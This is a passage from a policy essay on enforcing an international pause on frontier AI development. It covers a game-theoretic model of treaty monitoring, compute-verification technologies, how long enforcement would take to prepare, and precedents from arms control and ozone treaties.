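These values come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and control over advanced AI is worth another 4, which they expect to share equally unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff and pausing subtracts 0.2. If both pause, each country gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. A country that breaks out successfully gets 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2.

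This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both countries prefer a joint pause to a race, but without monitoring, each does better by advancing, whatever the other does.

Monitoring changes this by giving the other country a chance to respond. In the model, monitoring exposes a breakout at random times, averaging m findings a month. If a finding comes within the response window of w months, the other country resumes development and both end up in a race worth 1.0. If the finding comes later, the cheat gets 3.2. The chance that no finding comes in time is e^(−mw).

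A rational government will comply if the gamble is worth no more than the 2.5 it already has. Compared with a race, an undetected breakout gains 2.2 and compliance gains 1.5, so the chance of escaping detection must be no higher than 1.5 / 2.2, or 68%. This requires mw to be at least ln(2.2 / 1.5) = 0.383. Gan calls this number ξ and uses it to measure how tempting a breakout is. The monitoring needed is ξ / w, so halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

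The parties will also accept only a limited number of findings a month, m. The agreement is worth 1.5 more to each of them than a race, but each loses 27 for every unit of m, so neither will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month, or about one every 18 months.

The two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months long. If it is shorter, enough monitoring to deter a breakout would cost more than the agreement is worth.

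| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings needed per month | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The time states have to answer a violation falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. By month 24, the agreement is worth 0.70 to each country and a race is worth 1.0, so both would rather race. Even before month 18.9, the agreement is possible but not guaranteed, because two governments that each expect the other to race will both race.

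### A breakout would still probably succeed

At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that broke out would still have a 68% chance of success. The monitoring deters it because a 32% chance of losing a good agreement is just enough to make breaking out unattractive. This works only if the government's estimates and preferences match those in the model. A government that was more optimistic about escaping detection, or cared more about winning, would break out and probably succeed.

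Cutting a first-day breakout's chance of success to 10% would take ln(10) / 12 = 0.19 findings a month at the start of the pause, more than three times what either country is willing to pay for. With the most monitoring they would fund, such a breakout would succeed 51% of the time. Anyone who thinks a single successful breakout could kill everyone would want monitoring that makes success very unlikely, which the governments in this example would refuse to fund.

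These figures also hold only if the other country responds as soon as it learns of a breakout. If it takes one month to decide and restart, the agreement can last only until month 14.8, and if it takes two, until month 10.9. Each month of delay shortens the agreement by about four months. A procedure as long as the Iran deal's 65 days would limit the agreement to less than eleven months.

### What would extend the agreement

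The parties could prolong the agreement by making monitoring cheaper. At half the cost, it could last at least until month 31.8. Gan's example stops there because the pause lasts 36 months, and a breakout begun after month 31.8 could not succeed before the pause ended. At double the cost, the agreement could never start.

The two countries could also commit to the same amount of safety research and check that both do it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a three-year pause by about a third. Gan applies that reduction to the 10% risk in the game, which makes the agreement more valuable to both countries, so cheating is less tempting and they will pay for more monitoring. The shortest workable window falls from 6.89 to 5.44 months, and the agreement can last until month 25.5. Checking the safety research would cost little extra if the inspectors who check the pause could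 also do this.

Closely matched rivals have less time to answer a violation. A follower with as much compute as the leader, still six months behind and relying only on its own research, would catch up in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, which neither country would pay for. If monitoring cost half as much, the shortest workable window would be 3.45 months, so an agreement could at least begin.

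### How far to trust the numbers

As Gan says, no evidence supports the values in the game, and the dates depend heavily on them. If the leader expected to get 55% of control in a race instead of 50%, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating, and the agreement could last only until month 10.8. At 60%, it could last only until month 2.9.

The assumed risks of catastrophe matter even more. Gan also runs the game with the risks from the simulation itself, 2.3% for a completed three-year pause and 80% for a race. At those risks, a leader that caught its rival cheating would do better to keep waiting than to join the race. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring can deter it. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes survivable enough for the leader's threat to join it to be believable, and the agreement can hold from then until month 10.4. Forethought raises a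 similar doubt about whether governments would really destroy each other's data centres. In both cases, a government's threat is weaker the more it fears the consequences of carrying it out.

In a less dangerous world, where full-speed development carries a 25% risk of catastrophe, the leader's threat is believable from the start. But a pause is worth so little that, at the baseline cost of monitoring, it can last only until month 0.1.

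The main example also assumes that the follower always has 12 months to answer a breakout by the leader. This is optimistic, because the leader accumulates chips too. If the progress the leader could make in 12 months at full speed from the start would be decisive, its growing compute would let it make that much progress in less and less time, and the agreement could last only until month 12.4.

Gan's most doubtful assumption is that the leader has lost once the follower passes its frozen position. Once in front, the follower can no longer copy the leader, and its own research runs at only about 13% of the leader's pace. In the simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches top-expert AI first, at month 39.6. If only the first to reach top-expert AI wins, the follower's breakout fails and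 the response window hardly matters. The shrinking window is dangerous if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because it allows a crippling cyberattack.

The model includes the money spent on monitoring but leaves out false alarms and the secrets that inspectors might learn. Both omissions make an agreement look easier than it would be. But the model also covers only a single round, and governments that expected to keep renewing the agreement would have more reason to comply.

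The window shrinks as compute grows in every variation that has a window, so this result is much more reliable than the final date, though doubling the full-speed takeoff from 18 months to 36 moves that date only from month 18.9 to 19.1. The equations also imply that the window would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing, which is a further argument for Forethought's proposal to freeze chips first.

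### Plan A's five-year pause

Plan A's pause lasts from about 2035 to 2040, or 60 months, which extends far past all the dates above. Taken at face value, the model suggests that the pause would fail before it was half over unless monitoring were much cheaper.

The comparison overstates how fast the window would shrink, because compute grows fourfold a year in Gan's example but only about 1.6-fold a year in Plan A's scenario after 2034. A rough calculation at the slower rate suggests that the window would take four or five years, close to the length of the pause, to fall to 6.89 months.

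In another respect, the comparison is too favorable. Plan A would have let China catch up in compute and algorithms by 2035, so the two countries would be much more evenly matched than the leader and follower in the main example. With no gap to close, how long the agreement lasts depends on how long a lead must be to be decisive. If six months is enough, no agreement can start at the baseline cost of monitoring. If it takes twelve, the agreement lasts until month 12.4. Plan A's slower growth in compute would extend that to about month 31, which is still only half of the planned pause.

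Plan A's research transparency might close the rest of the gap by making violations easier and quicker to detect, but it would have to work very well. Plan A would also pause development at a much higher level of capability than the model assumes, where AI speeds up research far more and a violator would probably need less time.

### Better algorithms weaken a fixed threshold

Better algorithms erode a fixed threshold, and they would also shorten the time states have to respond, even if nobody made another chip. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has historically fallen to a third of its previous level each year. AI systems do more of the research now than they did in 2024, so the decline may now be faster.

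At a threefold rate, MIRI's limits would have to tighten as follows just to keep the same capabilities out of reach:

| Years after signing | Training limit (FLOP) | Largest cluster outside monitored facilities (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.2 |

After three years, inspectors would have to monitor individual chips. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, and doubt that anyone could or should monitor them. A quick procedure for lowering the limits, like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments, would help for the first few years, but it can't make a limit on single chips practical.

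The effect on response time is just as large. Suppose that when the treaty is signed, a violator's hardware would need 12 months to train a forbidden model. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the same hardware would need four months after one year and about 40 days after two. If the hardware also grew fourfold a year, as in Gan's example, the run would take one month after the first year.

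Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2 on its own, according to the same 2024 research. A jump of that size would shorten a 12-month run to seven weeks, perhaps before the treaty's council had met to discuss the jump. With steady progress, members would at least see the limits weakening.

If MIRI's restrictions on research slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year, the limits would take about eight years to weaken as much as they otherwise would in three. That would greatly help a treaty meant to last for decades.

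### How large a covert project might be

Plan A gives the most detailed published estimates of covert projects. Its median estimate is that a competent secret project in China could divert about 0.5% of the world's compute. Its estimate for the United States is similar but based on less study. In one version of its scenario, a covert project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100s when the world has about 200 million.

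One of the plan's designers estimates a risk of around 20% over the first ten years that a covert project overtakes the other parties to the deal, or comes close enough to force them to act. That is less than half the plan's estimate of the risk that the deal breaks down. Like the plan's other forecasts, these are its designers' own judgments.

Half a percent may be enough to matter. In Plan A's scenario, it would equal about 1.4% of American compute by 2040. The follower in Gan's model does its own research as fast as 1.7% of the leader's compute would allow, and it still passes a frozen leader within a year because it starts only six months behind and can copy. A covert project with the latest published methods might be in a similar position. Plan A estimates that such a project would take over a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, but that is much further than catching up with a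 rival that has stopped.

In either case, the open projects would have far more compute and could pull ahead again if their governments let them restart. An open breakout by the United States or China would be harder to answer, because the violator could use all of its chips. The other side would detect it immediately and have the whole response window to decide and act.

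## How long it takes to prepare enforcement

A government can use its response window only if monitoring already works when a rival cheats. Preparation time is how long states need to negotiate and ratify an agreement and build what enforcement requires. Published estimates for building the enforcement technology alone range from a few weeks to eight years.

Before a treaty can be enforced, negotiators have to settle the limits, the inspectors' rights and the penalties, and then each state has to ratify the result. Each party declares its chips, and the others search for any it left out. Engineers build and test the monitoring equipment, and someone has to recruit inspectors who understand data centres.

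Some preparation for enforcement has to wait for a treaty, since an American inspector can't enter a Chinese data centre until China agrees. But engineers can test a monitoring device on servers in their own country at any time, so a lot of the work could happen before countries sign one.

### What could start almost immediately

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates how long dozens of verification measures would take to prepare. Several would take less than a year, including a registry of who owns AI chips and where they are, inspectors who count the chips on site, satellite searches for new data centres, and a system to track the few thousand experts a secret project might need. Joint monitoring of everything that enters or leaves a data centre would take less than two years to prepare. START's inspectors did something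 similar at missile factories.

Electricity use is another early clue. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection, because facilities already meter their electricity and large training runs use a lot of it for a long time. But metering can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation, and nobody has published how often it would raise false alarms.

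Locating the chips would take more effort. Under Plan A, as Astral Codex Ten describes it, the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through the sales records of companies such as NVIDIA and TSMC, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides can audit. New chips would be easier to control because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones, but millions of older chips are already in use and nobody has tracked them centrally. The forecast that the two countries could find 98.5% of them depends on modelling of covert projects that *additional research for plan a* calls a "current best guess". If the countries had to build the licensed sites first, that would add four to twelve months, based on Finke's figure for a large data centre.

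States could also switch the chips off. This needs no new technology, and inspectors could confirm the shutdown from electricity meters. Scher and Thiergart suggest it only for emergencies and transitions, because people would lose every service that runs on those chips. IFP, an American think tank, argued in August 2026 that governments wanting a reliable deal today would probably have to rely on mass inspections or shutdowns.

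The crudest restrictions are therefore the quickest to enforce, but neither of the main plans is that crude. MIRI's plan would let people keep using existing models, so inspectors would have to distinguish inference from training. Plan A would also allow training up to a ceiling, so inspectors would have the harder task of distinguishing permitted training from forbidden training.

Slowing the connections between chips is a fairly simple way to allow inference but not training. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips that constantly exchange huge amounts of data, whereas chips that answer questions in text send out very little. Scher and Thiergart would divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. This requires networking equipment, cameras and inspectors, but no new chips and no access to anyone's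 code. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits separated training from inference, and the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype. The limits would also hamper models that produce images or video, and researchers may find ways to train with much less communication.

### Checking a computation without seeing it

More detailed rules need devices that confirm what chips are doing without revealing the owner's secrets. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* proposes a way to do this with parts that are mostly on sale already. Taps on the network cables copy the data passing between servers. Each tap turns the data into a hash, a short code that would be different if anyone later altered the data. The rival government receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data. The rival then picks some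 records at random. The owner must feed those records into an isolated computer, which compares them with the hashes, repeats the computation, and reports only what the two sides agreed to disclose.

Checking a small sample is enough because a serious violation would leave many records. If inspectors check one record in a thousand, a project that needs 3,000 forbidden records has about a 5% chance (0.999³⁰⁰⁰) of escaping notice. This assumes the taps capture all the traffic, so Cankaya would add guards, sensors and inspections of the wiring.

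Cankaya wants a system that states could deploy in weeks or months, at less than 10% of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1%. These targets come from a working draft, and nobody has met them yet. Amodo is piloting taps and recomputation on a single rack of NVIDIA chips. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the startup Lucid Computing runs a test bed where a government-funded team tries to defeat the devices and publishes its results, including the failures. By IFP's optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification.

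In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led team including Harack and Trager is more cautious. They think several months of focused work might be enough to design, build and deploy devices that sit outside the chips. But they judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today, and could do so after five years of serious effort. Their scheme also needs a neutral data centre, which nobody has built. Rival governments would build and guard it together, and neither could use it to steal the other's secrets.

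*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six layers of verification but gives no dates for them. Three are technical: security features inside AI chips, network taps, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so a cheat would have to get past all six. The layers that rely on people could offer some assurance with little preparation. A determined state could probably get around the technical layers until researchers solve many open problems.

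Redesigning the chips would take longest. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop a secure meter that counts a chip's operations, and that chips with the meter would take another 4 years to become widespread. Ansari surveys 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty most needs are also the least mature.

| Measure | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
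| Chip registry, chip counts, satellite searches | Under 1 year | Scher and Thiergart |
| Retrofitted network taps with random checks | Weeks or months to deploy (a target) | Cankaya |
| Monitoring for Plan A's licensed data centres | 1 to 2 years until the technology is ready | Astral Codex Ten |
| A secure processor sealed in a box with each existing chip | 1 to 2 years to develop, about 1 to make and fit | Scher and Thiergart |
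| Full verification of rules on data centre computations | Up to 5 years of serious effort | Harack and colleagues |
| Meters inside new chips | 5.5 to 8 years until widespread | Ansari |

### Why the estimates disagree

Some of these estimates end when a device works, and others when most of the world's chips have one. Plan A's one to two years is the time to get the technology ready. Scher and Thiergart allow about as long to develop their sealed processor, but then add a year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. If Plan A's equipment took as long to install, enforcement would start after two to three years. (The author of Astral Codex Ten has also recommended grants to groups that develop this technology, which makes for a well-informed judge but not a neutral one.)

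New chips may take less than four years to spread if compute keeps growing quickly. If it grows 2.25-fold a year, as AI 2027 forecasts, chips less than a year old would provide 56% of the world's compute, and chips less than two years old would provide 80%. Secure chips could therefore provide most of the world's compute within two years of going on sale. But this wouldn't happen under an agreement that stopped chip production, which Forethought recommends. The old chips would then stay in service, and inspectors would have to rely on retrofitted devices.

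The estimates also assume different adversaries. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume a hard case, in which states can spread training over many small data centres, algorithms improve quickly, armies and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and the treaty covers that work too. An agreement that exempted military sites would be easier to verify, but a government could hide forbidden training there.

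Preparation time also depends on how much computing the treaty allows. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Two thousand H100s running for two months at 40% of their rated speed would perform about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is four times MIRI's cap. A system built to their specification might suit Plan A, but inspectors under MIRI's proposal would have to watch much smaller clusters.

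On this evidence, a first version of the taps and bandwidth limits could plausibly be ready in the largest data centres in one to two years, if governments pay for it and the chip owners cooperate. A system that could withstand a serious attempt by a superpower to cheat would probably take longer.

### How long earlier treaties took

Past arms control treaties took many years to reach working inspections, mostly because governments spent so long negotiating.

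| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | Inspections began | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | August 1965 | July 1968 | March 1970 | February 1972 | 6.5 years |
| INF Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | July 1988 | 6.6 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | March 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | June 1997 | 17 years |

For the NPT, the period in the table runs from the first American draft to when the first inspection agreement under the treaty took effect, in Finland. West Germany, Italy and Japan had no such agreement in force until 1977. The process was slow even though the International Atomic Energy Agency had existed since 1957 and already had inspectors.

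The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated a whole class of American and Soviet missiles, took six years to negotiate, including more than a year when the Soviet Union refused to meet. Preparing for inspections took less than seven months after signature. The United States set up an inspection agency in January 1988, and its inspectors were at work in the Soviet Union that July. Their most elaborate device, an X-ray machine for checking missile containers as they left a Soviet factory, didn't come into use until 1990. An AI treaty could also start with inspectors on site and add complex equipment later. But INF inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would, since they only had to count and measure large metal objects.

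The Chemical Weapons Convention took much longer, but its members used the four years between signature and entry into force to prepare. A preparatory commission in The Hague wrote the procedures and trained inspectors, who started work within weeks of the convention taking effect.

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the clearest case of building a monitoring system before the treaty takes effect. The treaty still isn't in force because 44 named states must ratify it and several, including the United States and China, haven't. Its preparatory organisation has built about nine tenths of a planned 337 monitoring stations and laboratories, and the network detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. But the organisation can't carry out on-site inspections until the treaty is in force.

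States can move much faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union admitted it two days later, only after a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Experts drafted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in July and August. States adopted it on 26 September, and it took effect a month later. The drafters could build on guidelines that the International Atomic Energy Agency had published in 1985. The convention also required very little of states, which must report accidents that could affect other countries but accept no inspections and no limits on their reactors. States might agree just as quickly to report dangerous AI incidents, but a halt to training would require far more of them.

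### A sample timetable

Suppose negotiation takes 24 months and building the monitoring system takes 18. If the builders wait for the negotiators to finish, enforcement starts after 42 months. If they begin building within the first six months of the talks, enforcement starts after 24 months. In general, doing both at once saves as much time as the shorter task takes.

The table shows when enforcement would start if talks began in January 2027.

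| Negotiation | Construction | Start if in sequence | Start if in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 18 months | July 2030 | January 2029 |
| 24 months | 36 months | January 2032 | January 2030 |
| 72 months, as for the INF Treaty | 18 months | July 2034 | January 2033 |
| 6 months, after a disaster | 18 months | January 2029 | July 2028 |

Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. Leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic have also estimated full automation by 2028, according to IFP. The research organisation METR forecasts that AI will do more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. If Kokotajlo is right, the 24-month schedule would finish about when it is needed and the 42-month schedule a year and a half too late. If METR's forecast is closer to the truth, either schedule would finish in time, but negotiations as slow as the INF talks would not.

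These dates don't include time for ratification. The INF Treaty entered into force less than six months after it was signed, and a similar delay would move the 24-month schedule to July 2029. START took 40 months, which would move the schedule to May 2032. The parties could avoid some of this delay by agreeing to apply the treaty provisionally until it enters into force.

The last row of the table is the most useful for planning. After a disaster, governments might agree within months and then have to wait a year for equipment. If engineers had already built and tested it, enforcement could start after the talks as soon as the equipment was installed.

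### The case for building verification first

IFP recommends that the American government develop verification now, without committing to any restrictions. Its report responds to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of AI companies asked for the means to pace AI development. IFP mainly argues that better verification makes more agreements possible. If inspectors can only tell whether a data centre is running, governments can only agree to close data centres or leave them alone. Governments could restrict the most dangerous research and let everything else continue if inspectors could also tell what a data centre is doing. IFP warns that without this kind of verification, "pacing" AI could become a euphemism for pausing it.

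Poor verification narrowed the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. Other countries could not reliably tell small underground explosions from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans wanted seven visits a year, but the Soviets offered no more than three. American researchers had started Project Vela, a programme to detect nuclear explosions, in 1959, and its first satellites went up within days of the treaty taking effect. IFP wants a similar programme for AI. Better verification can also make a treaty possible. Harack and colleagues give the example of the INF Treaty, which became politically realistic because of new ways of verifying missiles in the 1980s.

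Early research could also help an agreement last longer by reducing the cost of monitoring. In Gan's model, halving that cost extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 31.8.

Enforcement also has to be ready before chip production spreads to more companies. Controls on chips work because so few companies can make them, and Ansari warns that this may not last much longer than it takes to develop the most secure mechanisms. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) therefore proposes starting to build a "pause button" for large training runs now, though it doesn't assume that the political will or the mature technology exists.

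The research would be cheap by AI industry standards. IFP thinks an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars. It also quotes an estimate of $37–50 million for a small, very secure data centre and $277–345 million for a larger one.

### What could go wrong

Governments might pay for these preparations and never use them. The test-ban network cost about a billion dollars, and the treaty still hasn't entered into force thirty years after states signed it. The network has been useful anyway, and IFP tries to choose projects that would also be useful without a treaty. For example, AI companies could use verification devices to show each other that they aren't training on dangerous virology data. The risk of waste is a much stronger objection to installing the devices everywhere. Even if Cankaya meets the 10% target, fitting them to $100 billion worth of hardware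 could cost up to $10 billion. It makes sense to pay for prototypes and realistic tests before there is a treaty, but probably not for a worldwide installation.

A second worry is that governments would keep the surveillance powers after the danger had passed. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could expose secrets, hinder innovation and concentrate power, and they would require several parties to approve any enforcement action. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that nobody would need to monitor ordinary computers, because training one frontier model would take 5–10% of all the phones and computers in the world. This argument holds for now, but it would weaken if the compute needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds each year, because after three years an equally capable model would take only 0.2–0.4% of them.

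The choice of technology affects how easily states could give up enforcement powers. They can unplug a network tap when a treaty ends, but a lock built into a chip lasts as long as the chip. Inspection powers sometimes end on schedule, as INF inspections did in 2001 after the 13 years the treaty allowed.

False confidence seems to me the hardest of these problems to avoid.

Iraq accepted NPT inspections of its declared sites throughout the 1980s, but inspectors learned of its large secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War. An AI monitoring system could fail in the same way. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, software recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. A government could also build a copy of the monitoring system and practise defeating it in secret.

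Monitoring can also lead to false accusations. If a test wrongly flags 5% of honest clusters, checking 1,000 of them would produce about 50 false alarms each time. Cankaya points out that if governments treat every glitch as cheating, the agreement will soon collapse, and if they excuse every glitch, cheats will blame their violations on faulty equipment. The parties therefore need to agree in advance on how to investigate whether error or malice caused an alarm, and they can't sensibly agree on penalties until they have done so. To write such a procedure, they need to know what ordinary malfunctions look like, which engineers can learn only by running the equipment in real data centres for some time.

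## Whether states must accept a danger before they restrict it

Trained inspectors and working detectors are useful only if governments want an agreement. People disagree about how worried governments must be before they will sign one. Some think most of the world must accept the danger first. Others think agreement is easiest early on, while nobody knows who would lose by it. A more pessimistic group expects no agreement until there has been a disaster.

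A treaty needs leaders in every essential country to accept the danger, and enough support at home to get through ratification, though the public may not need to understand the science. Experts can establish that the danger exists, but officials negotiate the treaty, leaders decide whether to sign it, and in a democracy the public can punish them for signing.

Each side also has to know that the other accepts the danger. Suppose the American and Chinese leaders both privately fear superintelligence, but each thinks the other sees it purely as a weapon. Each will expect the other to race, and may race for that reason alone. A joint scientific assessment could help by showing each leader that the other shares the fear, even if neither learned anything new about the danger itself.

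States can also accept a danger to different degrees. Finke argues that governments that believe more strongly in a danger will tolerate costlier and more intrusive verification, and gives nuclear weapons as an example. John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war at at least one in three, and states later accepted unprecedented international inspections under the NPT. The example is weaker than it looks, because the two governments that had come closest to nuclear war exempted themselves from inspections, which the NPT requires only of countries without nuclear weapons.

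### Ozone: a treaty before the proof

Some argue that all the major countries must accept a danger before they can sign a useful treaty restricting it. On this view, restrictions cost money now and prevent harm later, so voters and industries will tolerate them only if they believe the harm is real. A country that doesn't believe it will stay out or cheat, and a few such countries can ruin the agreement for everyone else.

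The treaty that protects the ozone layer mostly counts against this argument. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs, then common in spray cans and refrigerators, drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine that destroys ozone. American consumers and companies soon turned against CFC sprays. The scientific case then weakened. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) notes that the US National Academy of Sciences had predicted an ozone loss of 16%, but its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested only 2–4%. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, stopped funding research on substitutes.

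In March 1985, states signed the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which set no limits on CFCs. Two months later, British scientists reported that springtime ozone over Antarctica had fallen about 40% since the 1960s. No model had predicted the "ozone hole", and scientists argued over whether chlorine or something natural had caused it. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, even if not a scientific one. Formal talks on binding limits began in December 1986 and took nine months, according to the National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan Climate Hero* (2024).

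The delegates who signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 had little evidence of harm, according to *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* by Benedick (2005), the chief American negotiator. Thirty years of measurements showed no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emissions. The available measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. An Indian diplomat described the issue to Benedick as "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution," and the European Community led the opposition to controls.

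DuPont, the main producer of CFCs, did not accept the danger either. It told Congress in 1987 that ozone depletion was not an imminent crisis, according to the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. But it had backed international limits since 1986, for commercial reasons. CFCs were no longer very profitable, and DuPont expected to earn more from substitutes, which took more skill to make. Nobody would buy the substitutes while CFCs were available.

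Maxwell and Briscoe report that producers expected to charge five to ten times as much for CFC substitutes as for CFCs, although people often say that the ozone treaty succeeded because the substitutes were cheap. The substitutes were affordable because CFCs made up so little of the cost of a finished product. If CFCs made up 1% of a refrigerator's price, substitutes at those prices would have raised the price by 4–9%. *Of Montreal and Kyoto* reports that an influential American cost-benefit analysis also favoured the treaty on purely domestic grounds.

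Benedick still considers scientific consensus essential to the outcome. About 150 scientists from many countries had spent more than a year on a joint assessment, which gave the negotiators a common body of data. This consensus was narrower than the argument requires. Governments agreed on a description of the risk, including what nobody yet knew, but not that CFCs had done any damage.

Twenty-four states signed a treaty to halve CFC use before the danger was proven. Proof came almost immediately afterwards. An expedition to Antarctica linked the ozone hole to chlorine that autumn, and in March 1988 an international panel reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7–3%. The complete phase-out and near-universal membership came after this proof. Wide acceptance of the danger therefore seems to have affected how strict the treaty became more than whether it existed.

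An AI treaty could also start weak, but it would have two disadvantages compared with the Montreal Protocol. A compute threshold set too high might prevent nothing, whereas halving CFC use at least slowed the damage. AI companies also have no substitute product that they could sell at a better margin after a ban, as DuPont did.

### While nobody knows who would lose

A different argument favours acting before the facts are known. Any restriction benefits some states and hurts others, but before a technology exists, no state can tell which group it will be in. Each therefore judges the rule by how well a state would do under it on average. Few companies, laboratories or military units depend on the technology at that stage, also making it easier to restrict. Both advantages of acting early disappear as the technology develops.

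Suppose the winner of a race would end up 10 points better off than under a ban, and the loser 14 points worse off. A state with an even chance of winning expects to lose 2 points by racing (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 14), so it prefers the ban. A state with a 70% chance expects to gain 2.8 points, so it prefers to race. Any state that puts its chance of winning above about 58% will also prefer to race.

One weakness in the argument is that two governments can each believe they are 60% likely to win. Both will then refuse a treaty, even though at least one is wrong. Uncertainty about who will win helps only if governments admit to it. The United States is already ahead in AI, which removes some of that uncertainty.

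States have several times banned a technology before it was in general use. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 banned military bases and nuclear explosions on the continent, set aside the territorial claims of seven countries, and let members inspect each other's stations at any time. Nobody knew then whether the ice covered anything valuable. When mining began to look possible, members negotiated a convention to regulate it, but they abandoned the convention and banned mining in 1991.

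The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit. Neither superpower gave up much, since a bomb in orbit costs more and is harder to control than one on a missile. The Soviet Union built a missile that would fly part of an orbit before coming down, and kept it in service until 1983. The American government decided that the missile didn't break the treaty because it never completed an orbit.

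In 1995, states agreed to ban laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness. The ban nearly came too late, because a Chinese company was already marketing one. Just before the ban, the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind soldiers, and both China and the United States later joined. But the ban allows lasers that temporarily dazzle people or disable sensors, and armies wanted those more than blinding lasers.

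One objection is that states give up only what they don't want. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects the idea that hostile states will limit capabilities they consider critical to their political goals. The orbital ban fits this view, as does the 1899 ban on bombing from balloons, which several powers refused to renew once aircraft had improved. The Antarctic Treaty fits it less well, because its members tightened the rules when they had more to gain from breaking them, though nobody has yet found a deposit in Antarctica that would be profitable to mine.

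A state may also give up something it wants if the rule hurts its rival more. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as reasons to negotiate, and argues that governments often pursue several at once, as the Nixon administration did with the ABM Treaty. The objection is therefore too sweeping, but it is still a serious problem for anyone who cites these bans as precedents for AI, because the United States and China both badly want advanced AI. The blinding laser is the best example of two powers abandoning something they had developed, and it was a minor weapon.

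States can also be uncertain about a rival's intentions. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval in a rival country makes them more likely. A government that is 90% sure its rival would cheat won't bother to negotiate. If a new leader takes over in the rival country and that estimate falls towards 50%, a deal with strict inspections becomes worth trying. In September 1987, Ronald Reagan's advisers were still arguing over whether the new Soviet leaders meant to cooperate, and the two countries signed the INF Treaty three months later.

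### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Uncertainty about where a danger begins has the opposite effect in experiments. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten and gave each student money to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 and up to ten at €1. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, whoever bought it. If the group bought too few chips, a "catastrophe" cost every member €15.

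Groups needed 150 chips on average, more than the cheap chips alone could provide. Some groups knew the threshold was exactly 150, while others knew only that it lay within a range in which every value was equally likely. Before choosing, the students announced how much they would contribute, but these pledges were not binding.

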